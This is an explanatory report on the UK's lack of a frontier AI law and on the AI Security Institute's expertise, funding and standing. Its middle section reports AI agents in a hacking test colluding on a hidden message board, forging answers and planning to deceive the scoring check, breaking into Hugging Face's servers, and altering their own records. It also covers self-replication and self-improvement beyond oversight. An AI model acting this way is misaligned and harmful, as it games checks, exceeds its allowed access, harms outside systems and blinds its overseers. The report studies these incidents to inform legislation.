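# UK legislation on AI systems that are hard to control, and the government's technical expertise in AI

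## How Britain came to have an AI institute and no frontier AI law

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government research body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Ministers founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is not a regulator, and no Act of Parliament requires developers to submit those models for testing or keep them under human control. In early 2024, Conservative ministers accepted that binding duties would eventually be necessary, and later that year Labour ministers promised a bill. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced one.

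### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, while a narrow model does one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), a reply to a public consultation, defines frontier AI in its glossary as models that can match or exceed "today's most advanced models". That threshold moves every few months. This does little harm in a policy paper, but a company has to know on a given day whether an Act of Parliament applies to it, so a frontier AI law needs a firmer test.

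A developer is an organisation or person that designs, builds, trains or adapts AI models. This includes start-ups that adapt somebody else's model, so officials distinguish the few companies that spend very large sums on training the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A deployer, such as a bank that runs a customer chatbot on a model, uses a model to provide a product or service.

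AI agents carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, including its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, which limits what any power to switch a model off could achieve. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

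### How a law comes about

Each session of Parliament opens with the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the laws that ministers plan to propose. The House of Commons and the House of Lords debate each government bill and examine it line by line. It becomes an Act when both Houses agree on the text and the King assents. Members of either House can propose amendments, including ones that add new subjects to the bill. An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, but few of these pass without government support. Many Acts leave the detail to secondary legislation, which is made by ministers under powers in the Act and which Parliament can reject but hardly ever amend. Select committees, made up of MPs or peers from several parties, take evidence and publish reports. Ministers normally reply to a report but do not have to follow its advice.

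All of these routes are being pursued or considered for AI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new AI bill. Ministers are considering whether to add AI incidents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is in its last stages. Amending a bill already under way is quicker than introducing a new one. The present session began in May 2026, and Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, does not expect another King's Speech before late 2027. Ministers can introduce a bill that no King's Speech announced, but they would have to find parliamentary time for it.

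### Regulators first, 2021 to March 2023

The UK government made an early official statement on the subject in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021. It said it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that has roughly human abilities across most kinds of work and whose goals do not match what people intend. It told the Office for AI, a policy unit, to coordinate work on assessing long-term risk, including a look at the government's own technical expertise.

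The 2021 strategy was undecided on law. In 2018 ministers had agreed with the House of Lords that blanket AI rules would be inappropriate and that existing regulators should take the lead. The strategy gave reasons for keeping that approach: most harms from AI are extensions of older harms, the details have to be worked out for each use anyway, and a sector regulator can respond faster than Parliament can agree a regime for the whole economy. It also listed drawbacks, including contradictory requirements, overlapping remits and problems that no regulator covers. Officials promised a decision in a white paper (a formal statement of policy, often a step before legislation) in early 2022.

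The paper appeared on 29 March 2023, more than a year late. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), ministers kept the sector approach and gave regulators five principles to apply:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to introduce a statutory duty on regulators to have regard to them "when parliamentary time allows", but no government has since done so. Ministers also ruled out creating a new AI regulator.

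A scheme that governs AI by its uses is hard to apply to a model with thousands of uses. The UK government acknowledged that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, but it called specific action on them premature and chose to monitor them. Officials raised the idea of requiring developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They also argued that giving developers too much responsibility for the many ways third parties might use a model would hamper innovation. That argument is reasonable for misuse by customers, but it is much weaker where the danger comes from the model itself and how its developer handles it, a case the white paper hardly addressed.

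### The Taskforce, Bletchley and the Institute, April to November 2023

The government built up technical expertise in AI faster than it made law. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, as Computer Weekly reported. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, and the taskforce was at first largely meant to help the country build and adopt the technology. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June, the science and technology department employed one frontier AI researcher. By September he had turned the taskforce towards risk, and on 7 September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral party had to run the technical tests, since otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

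Viscount Camrose, a minister at the time, later conceded to a parliamentary committee that the white paper's tone, though not its content, had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, according to evidence published by UK Parliament.

On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, explained why he wanted the government to build expertise before legislating. He said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He also argued that the state should test AI models, because developers compete to build the best models quickest and only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

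A week later, on 1 and 2 November, Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that serious risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and they placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on frontier developers. The declaration has no enforcement mechanism. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met ten companies. The UK government (2023) published a statement, also voluntary, in which both sides recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models.

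Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute the same day, which made the Taskforce permanent. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: to test advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments and the public. Loss of control was one of four priorities for testing, alongside misuse, harm to society and the strength of safeguards. The Institute would not be a regulator, though its findings would inform regulation that others would write later. It also would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one.

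### Promises and a new name, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 the UK government changed its position on AI law in its response to the consultation on its white paper. Ministers wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". They made a case for binding requirements on the small number of companies developing highly capable general-purpose systems, but set no date for introducing them. Labour won the general election that July and promised in its first King's Speech to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it never introduced a bill to do so.

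At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology set out the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which all involve people misusing AI. He did not list loss of control, although he also said that the Institute's work would not change.

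Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 without a general election, since the governing party can change its leader, and so the prime minister, between elections. WXXI News' *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026) put the next election about three years away. Burnham therefore inherited a parliamentary session and legislative programme that had begun under Starmer two months earlier.

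His ministers have sent mixed signals. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In a speech on 12 October, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, told ITPro that she saw no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers in the plans accompanying the speech (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

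On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister, that AI was nearing a point where it could improve itself without human direction. He wants an international agreement under which people always keep control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts check their work. For now, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

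### What existing law covers

Britain does have laws that apply to AI, and the white paper listed many of them. An organisation whose AI system produces discriminatory results may breach the Equality Act 2010. Anyone who processes personal data must do so fairly, whether or not they use AI. Product safety law requires manufacturers to sell safe goods, and the special rules for medical devices, toys and electrical equipment can apply to AI built into those products. The Online Safety Act 2023, passed seven months after the white paper, requires search engines and services where users share content to reduce the risks from illegal material and material harmful to children.

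These duties apply only when AI is used in certain ways or has certain effects. Data protection law applies only to personal data, and many AI systems use none, as the UK government pointed out in 2021. Equality law applies only when somebody has treated a person unfairly, product law only to articles on the market, and online safety law only to content on a service that the Act covers. A developer training or testing a new model on its own premises may trigger none of these duties.

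In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Had the test taken place in London, no British regulator would have been responsible for checking the environment beforehand. Afterwards, the Information Commissioner might have investigated any leak of personal data, and Hugging Face might have sued. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime, but a prosecutor has to show that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard when an agent broke in against its developer's wishes.

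Narayan has put forward copyright as a less obvious candidate. He argued in the autumn that developing a frontier language model in Britain is already illegal, because training copies protected works, and that the country has in effect banned superintelligence. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the position, as Breese reported. Training is lawful on material that the developer owns or has licensed, and a developer who copies without a licence mostly risks a civil claim from the owners. Getty Images brought such a claim against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, but dropped the part about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened in the UK. Copyright may well push training abroad, but it doesn't require developers to keep control of their models, and people in Britain can still use models trained elsewhere.

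The Institute can test only the models it is given access to. During 2026 the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing new American models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October that the Institute's testing had resumed. A statutory right to inspect models might have strengthened the government's position, though perhaps not against a foreign state. Such a right would also be of little use to officials who could not judge what a developer showed them.

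## What it means for an AI system to be hard to control

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee about a cyber attack on a government department and about AI that might soon build its own successors. News reports treated these as one problem, but they are different, and public debate tends to mix them with two more. There are four problems in all: people can use an AI system to do harm; an agent can go beyond the task its developer set; a system can resist attempts to correct or stop it; and AI systems can take over the work of improving AI, so that new models arrive faster than anyone can check them.

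Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, drew part of this distinction in a letter he placed in the libraries of both Houses in 2025. He cited a warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people misusing them. Bill drafters have to go further, because a duty that deals with one of these problems can leave the others untouched.

### Misuse by people

Misuse needs a person who wants to cause harm, a model good enough to help, and safeguards that fail to prevent it. The model does what its user intends, so nobody has lost control of it, but the wrong person is controlling it.

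The attack that Burnham described probably belongs here. On 27 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to some of its online services. It later confirmed that a cyber attack was the cause. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that Burnham told MPs "the speed and nature of the activity" indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. The government has not named the attackers or the tools. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the department says there is no evidence that it lost customer data, and benefit payments continue.

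Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The NCSC describes human attackers who connect AI models to conventional hacking tools, so that the software plans steps, examines the results and adapts its next attempt. As IBTimes UK noted, the attackers exploited old weaknesses and the tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lack, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

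Nothing published so far suggests that an AI system attacked the department of its own accord, but the evidence is limited. Burnham's inference is based on the speed and character of the activity, which would look much the same to a victim if no person had ordered the attack. Investigators have not yet established who was behind it, so "AI-enabled" describes the tools used without specifying who directed them.

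A law against misuse can target attackers, as the Computer Misuse Act already does, or strengthen victims' defences, as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would. Ministers plan only to review whether the Bill should cover government services such as the DWP's. A law can also require developers to build safeguards into their models and watch for customers who get round them. Such a requirement would help less with open-weight models, which AISI considers particularly hard to protect against misuse, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. It would not address agents that misbehave while working for the company that made them.

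### Agents that overstep their task

An agent oversteps when it pursues its assigned goal by means that nobody authorised. A hard goal is enough to cause this, even without a hostile aim, if the agent is rewarded for success and its tools let it do more than the developer realised.

The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. When they write that an agent "believed" something, they are describing that written reasoning.

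OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and has to use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated from the rest. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw could not be exploited.

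Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They could install software from a shared internal store, where they noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them set up a message board by creating folders in the store's cache. About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they expected the scoring program to check their records and reject a flag obtained this way, so hundreds of agents worked together on ways to deceive that check. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. OpenAI had never implemented the check, so submitting a generated flag would have worked.

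The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for the site exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server return unrelated data, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because it would help the shared effort. At least one agent declined. A reader's comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post about the findings on the forum LessWrong, quotes it calling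 the activity malicious. A large share of the runs ended together around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July.

The cooperation is the most worrying part. Some agents took risks to gather information for the others, even though this would probably make them fail their own task. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. A developer that assesses one agent at a time would miss this cooperation.

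The figures cover one message board over less than a week. OpenAI set the period and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, which did not include how effective its safeguards were. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to OpenAI, and they continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The investigators examined neither. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

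Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised the systems of three organisations. The test environment was supposed to be closed, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner about the set-up had left it connected to the internet (Mondaq, 2026), so the models had not broken out. In about September, Anthropic disclosed another hacking incident, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) described in a link as the fourth of its kind.

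In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay matters more to a legislator than the damage, because the government could not investigate or warn anyone else for about three months.

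Overstepping is the easiest of these problems to write into law. A drafter can define it as an agent entering a system that nobody had authorised it to enter, without having to define intelligence or intent. Parliament could require developers to have the test environment checked before they run dangerous tests, to monitor agents while they work, and to report break-ins quickly. American companies have accepted a voluntary version of the monitoring duty. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies would announce a process by 31 December for internal controls to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways".

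### Systems that resist correction

A system resists correction when it acts to prevent people from changing, restricting or stopping it. It would have to be pursuing a goal that the correction would interfere with, detect that people were about to intervene, and have a way to evade them, such as hiding its activity or copying itself to other computers. It would not need anything like a wish to survive, because most long tasks are easier to finish without interruption.

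The July agents came closest to this when they tampered with their own records. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in doing so. About 7 per cent altered parts of their records, making them show one command while the agent ran another. The investigators found only small trials, but could not rule out better-hidden alterations. Agents that gave a reason said they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people. This is only limited reassurance, because human investigators rely on the same records.

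There is less evidence that a system could withstand attempts to shut it down. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments (operations without the company's permission), but could not make them robust against a determined effort to stop them. AISI had reached a similar view in December 2025. Transformer reported that success rates in AISI's tests of the skills needed for self-replication had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. But AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, and it had no evidence that any had tried without being prompted.

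A law on AI systems that are hard to control would have to act before a system starts resisting correction, because one that can do so reliably may also defeat a later order to switch it off. The law could require developers to test for the relevant abilities, keep records where AI agents cannot alter them, and show an outside inspector that their shutdown procedures work. In 2025 ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Alex Sobel's bill, suggested going further and banning certain capabilities, including unauthorised replication and breaking out of a test environment. Such a ban is difficult to set at the right level. Based on AISI's figures, some leading models might already have breached it in late 2025, although none was known to have tried to copy itself outside a test.

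### Self-improvement that outruns oversight

For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement. He uses the term for a process in which an AI system designs a more powerful version of itself, which can then design a still more powerful one. For this to happen, AI systems would have to do nearly all the work of research, including deciding what to try and judging unclear results. Each improvement would also have to make the next one easier, without progress stalling for lack of chips or data. Oversight fails if people can't check the work as fast as AI systems produce it, and that could happen well before the process is fully automatic.

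Estimates of the possible speed are judgements about something nobody has observed, and they vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cited research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that put the increase in the pace of progress at between two and 20 times. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a non-profit, has considered a thousandfold gain in capability within a year.

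The industry takes the possibility seriously. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose published safety policies covered risks from AI that improves AI. According to the policy institute IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

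Most of this work happens before a model goes on sale, and some of the models may never be sold, so a law that applies only on release would not cover it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules to the US Congress that would cover developers' internal work. Developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally, and outside evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. The state could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable new model to improve future ones.

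An inspector can check whether a company has observed a waiting period by looking at dates. It is harder to decide what counts as improving a future model, since an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a bug in training code is arguably doing that. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of only 14 days. The difference between this and a mandatory wait suggests how much more cautious a company can be when its rivals have to be cautious too. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

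### The Institute's letter to the prime minister

AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, gave the British government's most direct warning on the subject in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. Downing Street published it the next day. Their central judgement was that, if nothing changes, AI's capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, and that serious harm could follow. They qualified this judgement with the words "though remain highly uncertain".

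Their evidence came from three years of the Institute's research and from data shared by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups. Inc. Russia (2026) gave the main figures. In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the company's research work involved substantial use of AI. At OpenAI the average researcher was directing agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. At the prices outside customers pay, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' salaries. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

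The directors' argument does not depend on full autonomy. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can review, companies will have to hand the reviewing to other AI systems, and mistakes those systems miss can affect the next generation of models. Outsiders may learn of this late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying a report by Politico, added that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun. If that is right, a law that comes into force only after there is proof would be too late.

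The directors were blunter about safety techniques, writing that present methods have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). According to an account of the letter in HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, no known method fully ensures that a model always acts as its developers intend. These statements concern what researchers can demonstrate now, so they hold whether or not progress accelerates.

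The directors thought AI progress could speed up markedly as early as 2027, but acknowledged that they did not know when or by how much. A shortage of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could the models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. Many of the statistics are the companies' own internal estimates. This is a real weakness because Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only two weeks earlier, and rapid progress appeals to investors. The share of tasks on which Claude did most of the work also measures how research gets done, which may be a poor guide to how quickly models are improving.

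Burnham's language, including the phrase "dangerous tipping point", was stronger than the Institute's. Reports disagree about the source of the statement that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed it to the letter, while WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, attributed it to Burnham.

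The letter did not lead to a bill. The Institute instead plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research, and managing risk. Each developer now decides for itself how much risk to accept, and outsiders often cannot check whether it follows its own rules.

### How much the incidents prove

A sceptic can explain much of the 2026 record as engineering failures, without supposing that humans are losing control of AI systems. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, trained them to be good at hacking, and connected them all to a software store that was not designed to keep users apart. Anthropic mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. On this reading, the agents are software that is too persistent in trying to achieve a high score.

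The agents' abilities were also limited. They tried to find a general way past the scoring program they imagined, but never did during the period that METR and Redwood studied, and some crashed their own systems while trying. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10 per cent but considers the risk from current models low. He worries instead about the superintelligence that might come out of recursive self-improvement.

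An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), calls the debate about AI self-improvement unfocused and oversimplified, and points out that researchers have long used AI to improve AI. METR had just estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics replied that Anthropic had removed too much data from the public version for anyone to assess the claim, and that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. If that spending explains the acceleration, the models may be contributing little to it.

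The sceptics are right that none of these incidents shows a system that people tried and failed to stop. But blaming engineering failures is a poor argument against legislation, because safety law usually deals with such failures. They also seem to be common. METR documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion even if the motive was innocent, and the agents' own reasoning identified the intrusion as wrong. The systems' limited ability is also only a temporary protection. According to Mondaq, AISI reported in its own research that models' cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as the models become more capable.

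People disagree less about the law than about forecasts. The OpenAI employee who thinks fears of self-improvement are exaggerated also supports laws to keep people in actual control of AI development, and objects mainly to rules that would treat any use of AI in AI research as a danger. Somewhere between using AI in research and losing actual control of it, human supervision becomes nominal, and a drafter would have to find that point. Anthropic says that in August Claude did most of the work on about a quarter of research tasks while people supervised. That falls somewhere in this range, but nobody outside the company can say how closely those people were checking.

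## Building technical expertise inside government

AISI's directors relied on Anthropic's own figure when they told Andy Burnham how many of the company's research tasks were done mostly by Claude models. To decide how much weight to give that figure, someone in government has to find out what Anthropic counts as a task, who decided that the model had done most of it, and how hard the tasks were. It takes a specialist to judge the answers, although any official can ask the questions.

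Developers choose the training data, observe a model for months before anyone else sees it, and run tests they never publish. Their advice to ministers may be sincere, but a company that wants to release a model, raise money or see rules imposed on a rival has an interest in what ministers conclude. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly enough before release. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The government could not answer either question properly by relying only on what developers say.

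Drafters without technical knowledge can also write a rule that measures the wrong thing. For example, an easy way to define a powerful model is by the computing power used to train it, because an inspector can roughly check it. But developers can also get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, or by training a small model on a large one's output. A threshold based on training compute alone would miss some capable models and catch some harmless ones.

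The AI Security Institute compared models on hacking tasks and found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister considering restrictions on closed models with dangerous hacking skills would want to know this, because it suggests how soon anyone could download a model with similar skills.

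Governments can get advice from outside instead, and two private groups, METR and Redwood Research, carried out the detailed investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. But outside groups don't normally see secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, and they may not be available in a crisis. Officials are less independent, because ministers decide what they study and can stop them publishing it. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister gave another reason for building expertise inside government, saying it would first build capability in the public sector and then be able to regulate quickly where things go wrong.

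### Staff, pay and computing power

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as designed "like a startup in the government". The government's team grew from a single frontier AI researcher in June 2023 to more than 30 technical staff in London by May 2024, when ministers announced an office in San Francisco. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) put the number at over 100 in its annual report for the year to March 2026, by which time AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. These totals exclude the policy, operations and strategy teams. AISI lists seven examples of its research areas, from hacking to AI systems that evade control, so an even split of 100 people would leave only about 14 for each.

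Many of the senior staff came from the companies whose models they now test. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, previously led OpenAI's governance team. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a New York Times report, described four of the Institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax.

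Ordinary civil service pay would not have attracted many of these people. In 2024 and 2025 AISI advertised its most senior technical posts at about £145,000 a year. Slightly more than half of that was a "technical talent allowance" on top of a standard civil service salary, which let AISI pay more without changing the pay scales for everyone else. Leading AI companies still pay several times as much, so AISI also has to attract people with the work and the chance to see unreleased models.

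AISI has priority access to a public supercomputing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which academics also use. It needs the computing power for its own research and for running open-weight models, and it cannot spend the programme's money on anything else. The Institute can also direct more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, which gets it work from people who would not join the civil service.

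### Untangling the money

Ministers have announced several overlapping sums, so adding them together could count some money twice. The table lists the Taskforce's original budget and later figures from AISI, 10 Downing Street and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| When | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | The Foundation Model Taskforce, at first largely meant to help Britain build and adopt AI |
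| 2026 | £66 million a year | AISI |
| Last Spending Review | £200 million | Earlier money that the 2026 Budget adds to, with no breakdown |
| Budget, autumn 2026 | £120 million extra | AISI, over an unstated period |
| Budget, autumn 2026 | £500 million | Testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils |

The last Spending Review, in 2025, set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years. Three years at £66 million comes to £198 million, so the £200 million may be AISI's normal budget for that period rather than additional money, though the government has not confirmed this.

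The £500 million probably includes the extra £120 million for AISI, which would be just under a quarter of the total. No official breakdown accounts exactly for the rest. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) listed £165 million for biosecurity, £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. With AISI's £120 million, these come to £479 million, but Downing Street's description of the £500 million does not mention biosecurity, so the near match may be a coincidence. The trade body techUK added up a different selection in its *Budget Bytes* (2026) and reached "£415m+" for AI security.

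The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million has to last. The money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 per cent if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

### Legal standing and leadership

AISI is a directorate, a division of a government department with no legal existence of its own. Until July 2026 it belonged to DSIT. That month DSIT (2026) listed its agencies and arm's-length bodies, which have some independence from ministers, and did not include AISI. On 22 July Burnham broke up DSIT, and responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). On 30 November the web page with de Zoete and Burnikell's letter still described AISI as part of DSIT.

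As part of a department, AISI can do things that a private person may lawfully do, such as sign an agreement, test a model that a developer hands over or publish a report. It would need an Act of Parliament to compel anybody. It cannot demand a model or a company's records, order a change, delay a release or impose a fine.

Members of both Houses asked in 2025 whether AISI would get binding powers. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied in July that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra repeated that policy in October (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The policy doesn't cover dangers that arise before release, including many that AISI studies.

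No Act of Parliament created AISI, so ministers could shrink or close it without new legislation, just as they have already renamed it and moved it to another department. Some public bodies, such as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious science, are harder to change because Parliament set them up by statute, in ARIA's case in 2022. A similar law for AISI could guarantee that the Institute exists, appoints its own experts and publishes its findings, without giving it any power over companies.

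Henry de Zoete became AISI's director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He advised the prime minister on AI until July 2024 and helped set up AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, was head of safety in the 2023 Taskforce and later led AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. AISI calls both men directors. Ian Hogarth still chairs AISI, and its advisory board includes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

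### Access to ministers

AISI has unusually direct access to the top of government. In August 2025 Keir Starmer made Leung his AI adviser while she remained the Institute's chief technology officer. She split her time between the two jobs and reported to both Starmer and the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). When Burnham was prime minister, the Institute briefed him directly in its November letter.

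On 30 November Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose policy decisions bind the whole government. That could be important for AI, because the departments for business, defence, health and work all have a stake in it. Downing Street named no other members and did not give AISI a formal seat.

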